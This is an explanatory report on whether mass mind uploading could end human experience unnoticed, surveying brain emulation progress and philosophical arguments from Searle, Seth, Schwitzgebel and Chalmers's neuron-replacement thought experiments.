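# Mass mind uploading and the unnoticed end of experience

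## What uploading is, and how experience could end without anyone noticing

Mind uploading is a hypothetical procedure in which engineers copy the structure of a person's brain into a computer and run the copy as a program. This program, called an emulation or upload, would be detailed enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, or even a mouse's, but philosophers and futurists have spent decades considering what would happen if the technology worked and most people used it.

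Suppose everyone alive is now an emulation. The emulations work, marry and quarrel, and when asked how uploaded life feels, they say it feels fine, much like before. On some theories of consciousness, every such reply is false because emulations feel nothing. If those theories are right, human experience ended unnoticed when the last biological human died.

In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) mentions this outcome and sets it aside. He grants that it is logically possible that uploading will "gradually or suddenly turn everyone into zombies", which in philosophy are beings that act and speak like conscious people but have no experience. He expects few people to take the idea seriously once their own friends and relatives have had parts of their brains replaced and are behaving normally. He may well be right about what people would believe, but they would believe the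 same thing for the same reason if uploading did turn everyone into zombies.

### Scan, model, run

Uploading usually means scanning a particular brain in detail, building a software model from the scan, and running the model on suitable hardware. This description comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a workshop in Oxford. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how laboratories now approach each step.

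To scan a brain, technicians preserve the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron across the slices and marks where it connects to others, producing a wiring diagram, or connectome. Modellers give each neuron an equation for how it responds to its inputs, then adjust the numbers in the equations, such as the strength of a connection, until the model neurons fire as recorded neurons do. Finally, a computer runs the model, updating every neuron from moment to moment, while a robotic or simulated body feeds it sights and sounds and carries out its movements.

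Sandberg and Bostrom reserve the word "emulation" for a model that gets the insides right as well as the behaviour. Write x(t) for the state of a brain at time t, I for its inputs and O for its outputs. The brain follows two rules:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))
O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own rules F and G, simulates the brain if the same inputs produce the same outputs, within a tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, its states can be matched one to one with the brain's so that F = f, which means that the internal states follow one another in the same pattern. A copy of a real brain probably cannot meet this standard strictly, because even three neurons can behave chaotically, and in a chaotic system the smallest initial error grows until the copy and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer test, in which the model's errors need only be smaller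 than the brain's own noise, so that the emulation does something the original might equally have done.

In this definition, f describes how the states change, but nothing specifies what the second system is made of. Two people can therefore agree that a machine emulates a brain perfectly and still disagree about whether it feels anything. Engineers would not have to settle that disagreement to build the emulation. They need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts affect one another, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept that someone could have both without understanding how the brain produces consciousness.

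Chalmers distinguishes several routes from brain to computer, three of which matter here. Destructive uploading is the slicing procedure just described, in which the scan destroys the brain and the model runs afterwards. In gradual uploading, tiny devices attach to neurons one at a time. Each device learns to imitate its neuron and then replaces it, until nothing biological remains. Nondestructive uploading would record the living brain in enough detail to model it and leave it intact, though Chalmers knew of no forthcoming imaging technology that could do this. Destructive uploading seems most likely to come first, since mapping a brain's wiring is, in the words of Zanichelli and colleagues, "an inherently destructive process".

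If emulations have no experience, how experience would end depends on the method of uploading. Destructive uploading would end a person's experience at a specific time, while gradual uploading might end it without any identifiable moment of loss. Nondestructive uploading would not by itself end anyone's experience, because the original person survives. Experience would disappear only as the originals died and left emulations instead of children.

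### Experience, and what it depends on

"Experience" here means what philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. A creature has experience if there is something it is like to be that creature, such as when it tastes coffee or has a headache. The word does not cover intelligence, memory or the ability to describe oneself, all of which an emulation would have by definition.

Functionalism is the view that a system's causal organisation determines whether it has experience, whatever the system is made of. If neurons and transistors can form the same pattern of causes and effects, functionalism implies that both can support the same mind. On a substrate-dependent theory, whether there is any experience also depends on the physical thing that runs the process. Chalmers, a functionalist, points out that a simulated rainstorm is not wet but a simulated computer is a computer. Functionalists think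 experience is like computing, while believers in substrate dependence think it is more like wetness.

Chalmers distinguishes functionalists from biological theorists, who hold that no nonbiological system can be conscious. Biological naturalism, the view that experience depends on properties of living matter that a program does not reproduce, belongs in the second group. But a theory can make experience depend on the substrate without requiring life. Integrated information theory (IIT), one of the best-known theories in consciousness science, does this. Proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, it identifies experience with a physical system's irreducible causal power over itself. IIT allows for silicon minds if the chip's circuits physically act on one another in the right way, as they might in neuromorphic hardware, whose wiring resembles a network of neurons. Under IIT, an ordinary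 computer running a perfect simulation of the same network does not qualify. So uploading could end experience even if experience does not require carbon.

### Three questions that people run together

Chalmers splits the question "will I survive?" into whether the emulation will have experience and whether it will be the same person. The answers can differ, as they do for a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of you. The duplicate has experiences just like yours, but if someone kills you and spares the duplicate, you are dead. Chalmers argues that a good enough upload would be conscious, but is "genuinely unsure" whether it would be the same person, and would hesitate before a destructive upload.

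Whether an emulation has experience doesn't determine whether it is good that the emulation exists. It could have rich experience and be miserable, or it could lack experience and still write symphonies, which some people may value for their own sake.

This report is about whether emulations have experience, and what follows if they do not. Whether an upload is the same person as the original can seem more urgent to someone about to have their brain sliced, but that question has different consequences for the world. If uploads are conscious but are new people, mass uploading is a mass death, though the world still contains as much experience as before. Whether uploads are the same people does not much matter if they have no experience.

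### The argument in four premises

The worry can go wrong in several places, so it helps to write it out.

1. Humans survive only as digital emulations, running on ordinary computers.
2. A substrate-dependent theory of experience is true, and ordinary computers are the wrong substrate.
3. What the emulations lack matters a great deal.
4. The loss would not show, either in what the emulations say and do or in any test that someone might run on them.

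The first two premises imply that human experience ends, though any surviving animals would keep theirs. The third makes that ending a catastrophe, and the fourth explains why nobody would stop or reverse it. The full scenario requires all four, but one can fail while the others hold. For example, a community of people who never upload would make the first premise false without affecting the other three. Its members could also still worry that the emulations had no experience.

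The definition of an emulation partly supports the fourth premise. A person asked about their feelings says that they have them, so a model that behaves as that person would must say so too. The premise could fail only if some part of a neuron's work cannot be computed, in which case, as Chalmers notes, no program can duplicate a brain's functioning. Uploading would then probably fail visibly, with emulations that stammer or seize up, and a society that saw this would have no reason to move into computers.

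The following sections discuss the premises in the order in which the ideas entered the debate, not in numerical order. Premise 2 comes first, starting with biological naturalism from 1980 onwards. Next is the thought experiment of replacing neurons one by one, which is the main argument against premise 2 and also bears on premise 4. The section on economies of emulations, a subject the economist Robin Hanson introduced in 1994, covers premise 1. The section on integrated information theory returns to premise 2. The section on how much would be lost covers premise 3, and the one on reports and tests covers premise 4. The report then discusses proposed precautions and gives a verdict on the whole argument.

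### Where brain emulation stands

These questions matter only if emulation is possible and not too remote to be worth thinking about. Zanichelli and colleagues give the fullest recent account of the field, which they estimate employs fewer than 500 people directly. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams for the roundworm *C. elegans*, with about 300 neurons, and for the adult fruit fly, with about 140,000. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of single connections is about a cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007 percent of a whole brain. It contains roughly 16,000 identified cells, and human checkers had fully corrected the reconstructions of 104 neurons. Recording brain activity is even harder. No team has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons simultaneously, and the best recordings in the worm cover about half.

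The report also describes as unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones and individual proteins are all candidates. An engineer can test a detail by adding it to the model and checking whether the model predicts neural activity and behaviour better. But if a detail matters to experience and makes no difference to activity or behaviour, this test will never show that it should be included. The report does not address this problem because it explicitly leaves out consciousness, as the Oxford workshop did in 2007.

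In March 2026 a simulated fruit fly from the company Eon Systems drew wide attention. Coverage included The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The company's announcement, carried in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, described behaviours "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The team connected an existing model of the fly's brain, with about 140,000 simplified neurons and 50 million connections, to an existing model of the fly's body, and the two exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. The virtual fly finds food by taste, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats.

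Controllers that researchers had trained to imitate walking flies move the legs. The brain model only steers these controllers, through a small number of output neurons, whereas a real fly has more than 1,000 running down from its brain. Activity in the visual neurons is "somewhat decorative", and learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. By Sandberg and Bostrom's standard, the walking is simulation, because the movement looks right but a different mechanism produces it. Eon Systems calls the fly a research and demonstration platform, which seems fair. The fly and the 2025 report are not wholly independent evidence, because Philip Shiu worked on both. Zanichelli and colleagues also disclose that he holds equity in Eon Systems.

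The closest thing to a human-scale emulation is a 2024 project at Fudan University in China. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, the researchers simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120th of natural speed, for about five minutes of brain time. The number of neurons was right, but the researchers guessed the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show a single cell. Schons, who led the 2025 report, expects the first convincing human emulation in the late 2040s, with an error bar of 20 to 50 years, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. AI has already made parts of the work much faster; one Google tool cuts the human checking of traced neurons about eightyfold. Schons doubts that the whole process will speed up as much, because many of the slow steps involve handling tissue.

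Schons also expects the first human emulations to be generic, built from many people's data and without any particular person's memories or character. This matters for premise 1 because nobody would survive by becoming a generic emulation. Mass uploading also requires copying individuals, which Schons considers even more speculative and leaves out of the forecast.

In October 2026 MIT Technology Review surveyed six ways of preserving a mind (reposted by ChinaTechNews as *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind*, 2026). One was the "mindclone", a conscious software avatar of the kind that the biotech executive Martine Rothblatt proposed in a 2014 book. The article lists the status of mindclones as "Available in unconscious formats". Few people would dispute that today's avatars are unconscious, but these avatars are not emulations. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with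 a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would either remember or report that it could not. Calling an emulation unconscious would need an argument, because it would share the causal organisation of a brain that everyone agrees was conscious.

Costandi (2026), in *Afterlife*, reports that Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, paid the start-up Nectome a $10,000 deposit in 2018 to have his brain preserved for later uploading, a service that Nectome still does not provide. Costandi also cites a recent survey of American physicians in which more than a quarter found brain preservation at least somewhat plausible as a route to later revival.

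## The view that only living things have experience, from Searle in 1980 to now

The best-known early defence of premise 2, that ordinary computers are the wrong substrate for experience, is the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). Searle was responding to claims about programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote in the 1970s to answer questions about short stories. If a man in a story gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying, such a program can infer that he did not eat it. Some researchers held that the program literally understands the story. Searle argued that no program understands anything merely by running.

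### The Chinese Room

Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a heap of Chinese writing, which he cannot read. People outside give him a second heap, with English rules for matching its symbols to those in the first by their shapes, and then a third, with more English rules for which symbols to hand back. They call the three heaps a script, a story and questions, and they call the symbols he hands back answers, but he knows none of this. He eventually follows the rules so well that his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he still understands no Chinese. Since he has done everything that a computer following the same rules would do, he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

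Searle's argument concerns intentionality, a thought's property of being about something, rather than experience itself. An emulation could in principle have a headache without understanding the word "headache". But Searle says of pain and love, as he does of understanding, that a computer can simulate them but simulating them does not produce them.

Critics at Berkeley replied that Searle is only one part of a system that includes the rules and the scratch paper, and that the whole system may understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. This answer is weaker than it looks, because he assumes that if a process in his head understood Chinese, he would too, which his critics deny. Also, no one could memorise the workings of 86 billion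 neurons, so our intuitions about a man with a program in his head come from imagining programs far smaller than a brain.

### Simulating the brain itself

Another reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley and MIT, describes an emulation, a program that would simulate, synapse by synapse, the neurons firing in a Chinese speaker's brain as the speaker reads a story and answers questions about it. Anyone who denies that this machine understands the story seems to have to deny that the speaker does.

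Searle responds by imagining that the man in the room operates a huge set of water pipes instead of working with paper, with one connection for each synapse in the speaker's brain. When Chinese symbols come in, he looks up which valves to open and close, and once he has turned them, the answers come out at the far end. The man does not understand Chinese, and Searle thinks it absurd to say that the pipes do, or that the man and the pipes together do. He argues that the simulation copies the formal pattern of the firings but lacks the brain's causal power to produce mental states, which is what matters.

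Searle leaves it to science to identify that power. He allows that Martians with a different chemistry might have minds, and compares the question to whether anything other than chlorophyll can carry out photosynthesis. But he insists that a mind needs something with the brain's causal powers, and that a program has no such powers of its own.

Without an account of the brain's power to produce experience, Searle's water-pipe example persuades only by seeming absurd, and Chalmers has a good answer to that. Nobody has any idea how either silicon or neurons could give rise to experience, and he finds the gap equally wide in both cases. If we did not know from our own case that brains have experience, a description of cells passing charged atoms across their membranes would seem no more promising than a description of water moving through pipes.

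Searle agrees that if someone put the simulated brain into a robot that behaved just like a person, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit the robot with a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He would stop doing so on learning that a program produced the behaviour. In a society of emulations, everyone would already know that a program produced their own behaviour and everyone else's. To follow Searle, each of them would have to conclude that it had no mind, which a faithful copy of an ordinary person is unlikely to do.

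### Storms, sugar and computers

Searle also introduced the most popular comparison in this debate. Nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to get them wet, or a simulation of lactation or photosynthesis to produce milk or sugar. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci later adopted the photosynthesis example. The blog post *Consciousness is not like photosynthesis* (2013) quotes him telling the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that you can simulate every chemical reaction in photosynthesis and still get no sugar. The blogger thinks the analogy fails and that Yudkowsky showed this in the discussion.

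Chalmers's answer, that a simulated computer is a computer, rests on the idea of an organisational invariant, a property that any two systems with the same pattern of causal organisation must share, whatever they are made of. Wetness is not such a property, but being a computer is, and Chalmers holds that experience is too. If he is right, a good enough emulation has the same kinds of experience as the brain it copies. The next section covers his main argument for this view, in which devices replace neurons one at a time.

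Under this definition, functionalists need a reason to believe that two systems with the same organisation can never differ in experience. Their opponents need to identify a feature of brains that goes beyond organisation and give a reason to believe that experience depends on it. The opponents' case is easy to make for wetness, because we know that being wet means having water on you, and a computer forecasting rain stays dry. Sugar can be weighed, but there is no agreed account of what experience consists in and, as Chalmers notes, no "consciousness meter" to detect it. So although the storm and the simulated computer illustrate the two classes well, they don't help us decide which class experience belongs to.

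In 2014 Pigliucci replied directly to Chalmers in *Mind uploading: a philosophical counter-analysis*. According to a reconstruction of his argument published by the IEET, a think tank, a conscious upload is possible only if we know how to make a functional isomorph of the brain, a system whose parts interact in the same pattern as the brain's but are made of something else. Pigliucci argues that we do not know what that takes, and concludes that a conscious upload is not possible. One of his reasons for saying we do not know is that a computer model of photosynthesis only simulates the process and could not take its place.

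This conclusion is too strong, because ignorance of how to build something shows at most that we cannot yet build it on purpose. Sandberg and Bostrom's engineers might build an emulation without understanding how the brain produces consciousness. The comparison with a leaf also fails in a respect that Pigliucci's argument depends on. A simulated leaf cannot replace a real one because the plant needs sugar, but a computer can send the signals that muscles need from the brain, so an emulation could take over much of the brain's work. The emulation would still lack experience if the brain produces experience in addition to these signals, as a leaf produces sugar, but whether it does is the point in dispute.

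Functionalists have their own difficulty, which is saying what a causal organisation is. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, simulated a toy brain with five neurons and two inputs. Green light switched on both inputs and made all five neurons fire, while red or blue light switched on at most one input and made only one neuron fire. They recorded every neuron's voltage under green light. Then they showed green light again, this time with a simulated device on each neuron, set to inject current if the voltage strayed from the recording. It never strayed, so the devices did nothing and the activity unfolded as before. But under red light, the devices would have forced the "green" firing anyway. The network's response no longer depended on the light, so by the usual definition it was no longer performing the same computation.

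If experience depends on computation, then devices that never act can change what someone feels. This is uncomfortable, but a functionalist can accept it, because a causal organisation includes what would have happened as well as what did. But the puzzle does not favour biology, because it would also arise if someone attached the devices to living neurons.

### Seth on why brains have no software

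Searle did not say what the brain's special power was. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), looks for it in the process of staying alive. He defends the claim that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. His article is mostly about AI, but he argues mainly against the view that the right computation is sufficient for consciousness, and most hopes for uploading depend on that view.

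Engineers design computers so that software is separable from hardware. The same program gives the same result on any suitable machine, and a programmer can predict what it will do without knowing about the transistors. Seth doubts that anyone could divide a brain this way. Nitric oxide, which neurons use for signalling, passes through cell membranes, so its effects are not confined to the connections between neurons. Some neurons seem to fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their own metabolism, so the same spike could both carry a signal and help maintain the cell. There was no evolutionary reason to keep these functions separate, and new ones evolved on top of existing chemistry.

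How far this goes is partly an empirical question. Seth describes recent measures of whether knowing a system's fine details improves predictions of its large-scale behaviour. A working computer is designed so that it does not, but in a brain it might. The answer would interest people who build emulations as much as people who doubt them, because it would show how much detail an emulation needs.

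Seth also makes a positive case from two directions, the first of which is perception. According to the theory of predictive processing, the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory signals and corrects the guesses when the signals do not fit. Perception is the brain's current best guess. Some guesses are about the inside of the body, such as heart rate or blood oxygen, and their purpose is control. The brain predicts the level the body needs and then acts to make the prediction come true. Seth thinks an emotion is a perception of how well this regulation is going, which explains why emotions feel good or bad, whereas sights mostly present objects in space.

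The other direction starts with the cell. A living cell continually rebuilds its own parts and the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, which biologists call autopoiesis, or self-production. A car factory makes cars and does not make itself. Seth connects self-production to prediction through the free energy principle, a mathematical account of how organisms persist. To stay alive, an organism has to remain within a narrow range of states, so its sensory signals s must not be too improbable for a creature of its kind. It cannot calculate that improbability directly, but it can reduce a quantity F that is never smaller:

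F ≥ −ln p(s)

Under common assumptions, reducing the free energy F amounts to reducing prediction errors. Metabolism involves thermodynamic free energy, and Seth suggests that the two are in some physical sense the same. If they are, the predictions behind our feelings extend into the chemistry that keeps us alive, and there is no separate level that we could call software.

Seth reports that scientists still dispute both this equivalence and the free energy principle. Some of the physics he cites also does not distinguish brains from machines. Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, applies to chips as well as neurons. The larger difficulty is inferring what feelings require from what they are about. Human emotions may well track the regulation of a living body, but an emulation with a simulated body would track the regulation of a simulated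 heart, and someone still has to show why that would feel like nothing. Seth in effect acknowledges this difficulty when he separates two views. The first, which he considers easier to defend, is that we can understand consciousness only in the light of our nature as living things. The second is that consciousness in some stronger way depends on living material, and only this view gives a reason to doubt that emulations would be conscious.

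In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), an essay for the magazine Noema, Seth addresses uploading directly. He argues that a brain emulation, however detailed, will have experience only if computation is sufficient for experience, so people who hope to be uploaded are assuming what they need to prove. He also sees something close to a contradiction in the plan. If abstract networks of simple neurons capture everything that matters, there is little need for a very detailed model. If the detail is needed, that suggests that something other than computation matters, and then simulating a brain is no more likely to produce a person than simulating a hailstorm is to produce hail inside the UK weather service's computers.

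The first point is sound, since no amount of detail can prove functionalism. The second is less convincing, because the need for detail may show only that the relevant organisation is fine-grained, down to ion channels or molecules, which a functionalist can accept.

In the essay, Seth concedes that he has no conclusive argument and that biological naturalism remains a minority view. In the article, he writes that his case "may well be wrong in the details, or wrong altogether". He does not rule out a conscious machine, but he thinks it would have to be alive in some relevant sense, though it might not be carbon-based.

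### What a finer model could copy, and what it could only describe

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) surveys fourteen objections to digital consciousness and lists two biological ones separately. One is that the brain's levels, from molecules upwards, interlock too tightly to be separated. The other is that living self-organisation is itself fundamental to consciousness. An engineer can respond to the first by modelling more detail, but the second would apply to even the most detailed model imaginable. Seth's examples look different when they are divided between these two objections.

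| Feature of a living brain | What a detailed emulation could copy | What it could only describe |
|---|---|---|
| Nitric oxide spreading through tissue | Its concentration at each point and its effect on nearby neurons | The gas |
| Spikes that protect a neuron from chemical damage | When they occur and what they set off elsewhere | The damage and the protection |
| Electromagnetic fields | Their influence on firing | A field with the brain's own shape and strength |
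| Continuous change | Timing, to any chosen precision | Change that does not proceed in steps |
| Regulation of the body | Predictions about a simulated heart, and their correction | A heart that someone's life depends on |
| Metabolism and self-production | Their effects on how each cell behaves | A cell that makes its own parts |

The middle column has practical limits. Tracking nitric oxide at every point in a brain may never be feasible, and digital models only approximate continuous processes. But Sandberg and Bostrom's standard allows errors smaller than the brain's own noise, and if a model could not meet that standard, the emulation would probably malfunction visibly.

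Most of Seth's evidence that brains lack a software level belongs in the middle column. The protective spikes are evidence because they alter the firing, and a modeller can include anything that alters the firing. To show that emulations feel nothing, Seth needs evidence that the right-hand column matters apart from its effects. That is much harder to find, because nobody can remove a living brain's metabolism while keeping its activity. Seth mentions the biochemist Nick Lane's proposal that anaesthetics work by disrupting mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. Even if Lane is right, the anaesthetic also changes how neurons fire, so a functionalist can explain the loss of consciousness equally well.

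Seth allows that the special properties of living matter might turn out to be patterns of organisation at a finer scale. "Then so be it", he writes, because life would still matter. But this would change a great deal for emulations. If experience depends on molecular organisation, the question is whether a computer running a molecule-by-molecule model has that organisation or only describes it. Chalmers thinks a perfect model has it, while integrated information theory gives a reason, unrelated to life, to think it does not.

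### Mortal computation

The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton introduced the term "mortal computation" for computation that dies with its hardware. Ordinary software is immortal in this sense, because anyone can copy it to a new machine. Immortal computation uses a lot of energy, since the machine must keep correcting itself so that every 1 stays a 1 and every 0 a 0. Because brains use very little energy for what they do, Seth infers that their computation cannot be immortal, and that if they compute at all, their computations are tied to particular pieces of tissue.

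In *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, the philosopher Wang Huaping (2026) uses this idea to argue against uploading. Wang lists three features of mortal computation and finds a counterpart for each in consciousness. Mortal computation dissipates energy, and the brain's energy use falls sharply under deep anaesthesia. It is idiosyncratic, because each system adjusts to the quirks of its own hardware, much as an experience always belongs to one subject. It also degrades, as consciousness does in sleep, dementia and death. Wang concludes that consciousness is a mortal computation and that an emulation running as ordinary software would not be conscious.

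These parallels are loose. A kidney also burns energy, is marked by its own history and wears out, so the three features do not explain why anything has experience. They might still be necessary for it, but the parallels do not show that. The server running an emulation also draws power, gives off heat and eventually fails, so Wang's point has to be that the emulation's program does not depend on its particular server the way a neuron's activity depends on its particular chemistry. That is true, but a functionalist will ask why this difference matters for experience.

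The energy argument has a similar gap. It is good evidence that brains work differently from laptops, but it does not rule out a machine that does the same job using more energy. Seth anticipates this objection and replies that the machine would carry out a different computation, even if its inputs and outputs matched the brain's. He admits that people could disagree about whether the difference matters, since that depends on whether functionalists care about the exact computation or only its overall behaviour.

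Wang ends with a paradox. If the upload is not conscious, its survival is worthless. If it is conscious, its consciousness is tied to its own hardware and belongs to "it", no longer to "me". Either way, uploading fails a person who hopes to live forever. For humanity as a whole, experience would end only if the uploads were not conscious. On Wang's account, a conscious upload would require mortal hardware, so an uploaded society on ordinary computers would have no experience.

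### Minds with other chemistries

In June 2026 the University of California, Riverside publicised a new argument on the other side. Sanford (2026), in *Consciousness likely not unique to earthlings, paper says*, reports that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks consciousness almost certainly does not depend on flesh and blood. The working paper itself, Pober and Schwitzgebel's *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* (2026), has three premises:

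1. Over its lifetime, the observable universe contains at least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species, meaning species capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation.
2. These species differ substantially in their chemistry.
3. Some of those with a different chemistry are conscious.

The first premise requires only one technological civilisation per billion galaxies, and the median estimate in a survey of scientists was more than one per galaxy. For the second, Pober and Schwitzgebel draw on astrobiology. Life elsewhere could use different amino acids, or live in sulphuric acid instead of water and build silicon into its carbon chains. The third rests on a principle from *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel and Pober, 2026): unless we have evidence to the contrary, we should not suppose that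 we are specially privileged among sophisticated beings in having consciousness. The principle is modelled on the astronomers' assumption that Earth has no special place in the universe. Pober and Schwitzgebel therefore assume that at least 200 of the thousand species are conscious, and think it unlikely that all 200 share our chemistry.

This is a good argument against tying experience to earthly biochemistry, but neither Searle nor Seth does that. Every species in the premises is alive, and the aliens presumably metabolise and repair themselves, so Seth could accept the conclusion and keep his view. The argument weakens one of his supporting remarks, that every conscious system we know of is alive. Those systems also all come from Earth, and Pober and Schwitzgebel give good reasons not to conclude much from that.

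Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about computers. Pober assumes that a material cannot support consciousness until we have some reason to think it can, and he finds no such reason for present-day chips. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we accept that other chemistries can support consciousness, anyone who excludes silicon should explain why, provided that silicon can support sufficiently sophisticated behaviour. An emulation would meet that condition by definition.

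Even so, Schwitzgebel's position does not imply that emulations would have humanlike experience. He and Pober grant that humanlike consciousness might require humanlike functions so finely detailed that only cells very similar to our neurons could perform them. In that case, an emulation might have some form of experience, but one quite unlike the human experience it would describe when asked.

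## Replacing neurons one by one, and whether the person would notice a loss

Functionalists think they can show that an emulation would not describe rich human experience while having little or none. They ask what would happen if surgeons turned a living brain into a machine one neuron at a time. Philosophers were discussing versions of this thought experiment by 1980. The roboticist Hans Moravec later gave his own version and suggested that the person's experience would not change at all, as *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* (2014) recounts. The most influential version is in Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). Philosophers use "qualia" to mean the qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.

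The surgeons first replace one neuron with a silicon chip. Sensors turn the electrical and chemical signals that reach the chip into digital ones, the chip computes what the neuron would have done, and other devices turn the result back into electrical and chemical signals. Next they replace a neighbouring neuron. The two chips can exchange digital signals directly, so the surgeons remove the converters between them. As the silicon region grows, chemical signalling remains only at its edge and eventually disappears. If glial cells affect the processing, the surgeons replace those as well. Each chip responds to every input as its neuron would have, so the brain keeps its causal organisation and the person goes on talking and acting as before.

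### Searle's three outcomes

Searle told the story from the patient's side in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). Your brain is deteriorating and you are going blind, so doctors put chips into your visual cortex, and your sight returns. The damage spreads and they add more chips, until your whole brain is silicon. The philosopher Daniel Dennett quotes Searle's three possible outcomes in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1993).

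Searle describes three possible outcomes of gradually replacing your neurons. In the first, your mental life continues unchanged, which he finds empirically absurd but logically possible. In the second, your mind survives but gradually loses control of your body, and you lie paralysed and aware while the doctors give you up for dead. In the third, the most relevant here, your experience shrinks while your behaviour stays the same. The doctors hold up something red and ask what you see. You want to cry out that you are going blind, but you hear your voice say, without your control, that you see a red object.

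Searle concludes that in this case the chips have not reproduced consciousness. Dennett replies that this does not follow, because a new consciousness with your name and memories may be speaking while you die. Neither you nor the doctors could tell. If that happened, you would be gone, but the new consciousness would still have experiences.

Chalmers objects that the amazement of Searle's trapped patient, and his wish to cry out, would be new mental states with nothing in the brain to correspond to them. The remaining neurons are doing just what they would have done without the surgery, and Searle does not suppose that the chips have beliefs of their own. This objection seems right, and it makes the worry about uploading worse, because if chips do remove experience, the patient will believe that all is well instead of noticing the loss with horror.

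### Fading qualia

Chalmers is defending the principle that experience is an organisational invariant, like being a computer. Two systems count as having the same organisation if they match in enough detail to settle how they would behave, and he expects the level of neurons to be sufficient. His argument starts by assuming that the principle is false:

1. Suppose that an all-silicon isomorph of a conscious person has no experience.
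2. Then experience disappears somewhere between the person and the isomorph, either at a single replacement or gradually over many.
3. It is very unlikely that one tiny replacement could end rich experience.
4. Gradual fading would produce a conscious, rational person who is badly wrong about their own present experience, which is also unlikely.
5. So the isomorph probably does have experience.

For step 3, suppose that replacing one neuron with a chip does seem to end experience all at once. In his later essay on uploading, Chalmers suggests replacing that neuron's parts one at a time. Either experience fades over those smaller steps, or it ends at one of them, in which case the surgeons can divide that step too. Eventually they find either gradual fading or a few molecules whose replacement ends all experience of colour and sound. Swapping those molecules back and forth would switch that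 experience on and off, and no known law of nature includes a jump like that.

Some systems do collapse after a small change, though. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, discusses a model that Sebastián and Martínez proposed in 2024, in which the vividness of experience, H, changes over time like this:

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

L rises and falls with the number of active neurons and can be negative. When L is 0, H can settle at 1. This level falls as L falls, reaching about 0.7 when L is −1/4. Below that point H can settle only at zero, so losing one more neuron could end an experience that was still quite vivid. Mogensen points out that Sebastián and Martínez give no reason to think that vividness obeys such an equation. In any case, H still passes through every value between 0.7 and zero on its way down, so the person would have faded experience for a while.

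An example makes step 4 easier to judge. A greengrocer is partway through the series of replacements, and her experience of colour has faded to shades of grey. She is sorting red tomatoes from green ones. A red and a green tomato that are equally light look the same shade of grey to her, but her visual system still distinguishes the wavelengths, so she puts each in the right crate. When asked about the red ones, she says they are a gorgeous, vivid red. She is not lying, and if a belief is a state that plays a certain part in reasoning and action, she also believes what she says.

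An ordinary colour-blind grocer puts tomatoes in the wrong crates and can find out why. Chalmers notes that when experience fades in everyday life, as it does when we fall asleep, our abilities fade with it. The greengrocer in the thought experiment has lost no ability. She is sensible and attentive, yet she is wrong about the colour of everything she sees and cannot discover her mistake. Chalmers thinks it far more likely that red still looks red to her. He allows that an all-silicon isomorph with no experience would be less strange, because there would be nobody to be mistaken.

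People often give the argument in a weaker form. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents it as an induction, in which replacing one neuron makes no difference to consciousness, so replacing the next makes none, and so on through the whole brain. The same reasoning would prove that a single grain of sand is a heap. Chalmers does not rely on this induction. He accepts that experience could in principle fade by degrees, but objects to what people would be like partway through the replacement.

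### Dancing qualia

Even if this argument works, it shows only that the isomorph feels something. Red things might look blue to it, but it would not be systematically wrong like the greengrocer, because it would still experience a difference wherever it reported one. Chalmers adds a switch to the thought experiment to show that isomorphs have the same kinds of experience as the original.

Suppose that you see red where your silicon isomorph sees blue, and imagine replacing your neurons with silicon a tenth of the brain at a time. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable steps to connect them, so two neighbouring systems in the series must have noticeably different experiences while sharing nine-tenths of their parts. For simplicity, suppose that you are one of the two and that the other sees blue. Surgeons copy the silicon circuit that makes the difference, install it in your head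 beside the neurons it duplicates, and add a switch that puts one or the other in control. When they flip the switch, your experience of the apple on your desk changes from red to blue, and they can make it alternate by flipping the switch back and forth. However hard you stare, you notice nothing, because your causal organisation is the same whichever circuit is in control.

In 1995 Chalmers found this even harder to believe than fading. He argued that if it were possible, it might be happening to us all the time, since the molecules in our neurons are always changing while the neurons keep doing the same job.

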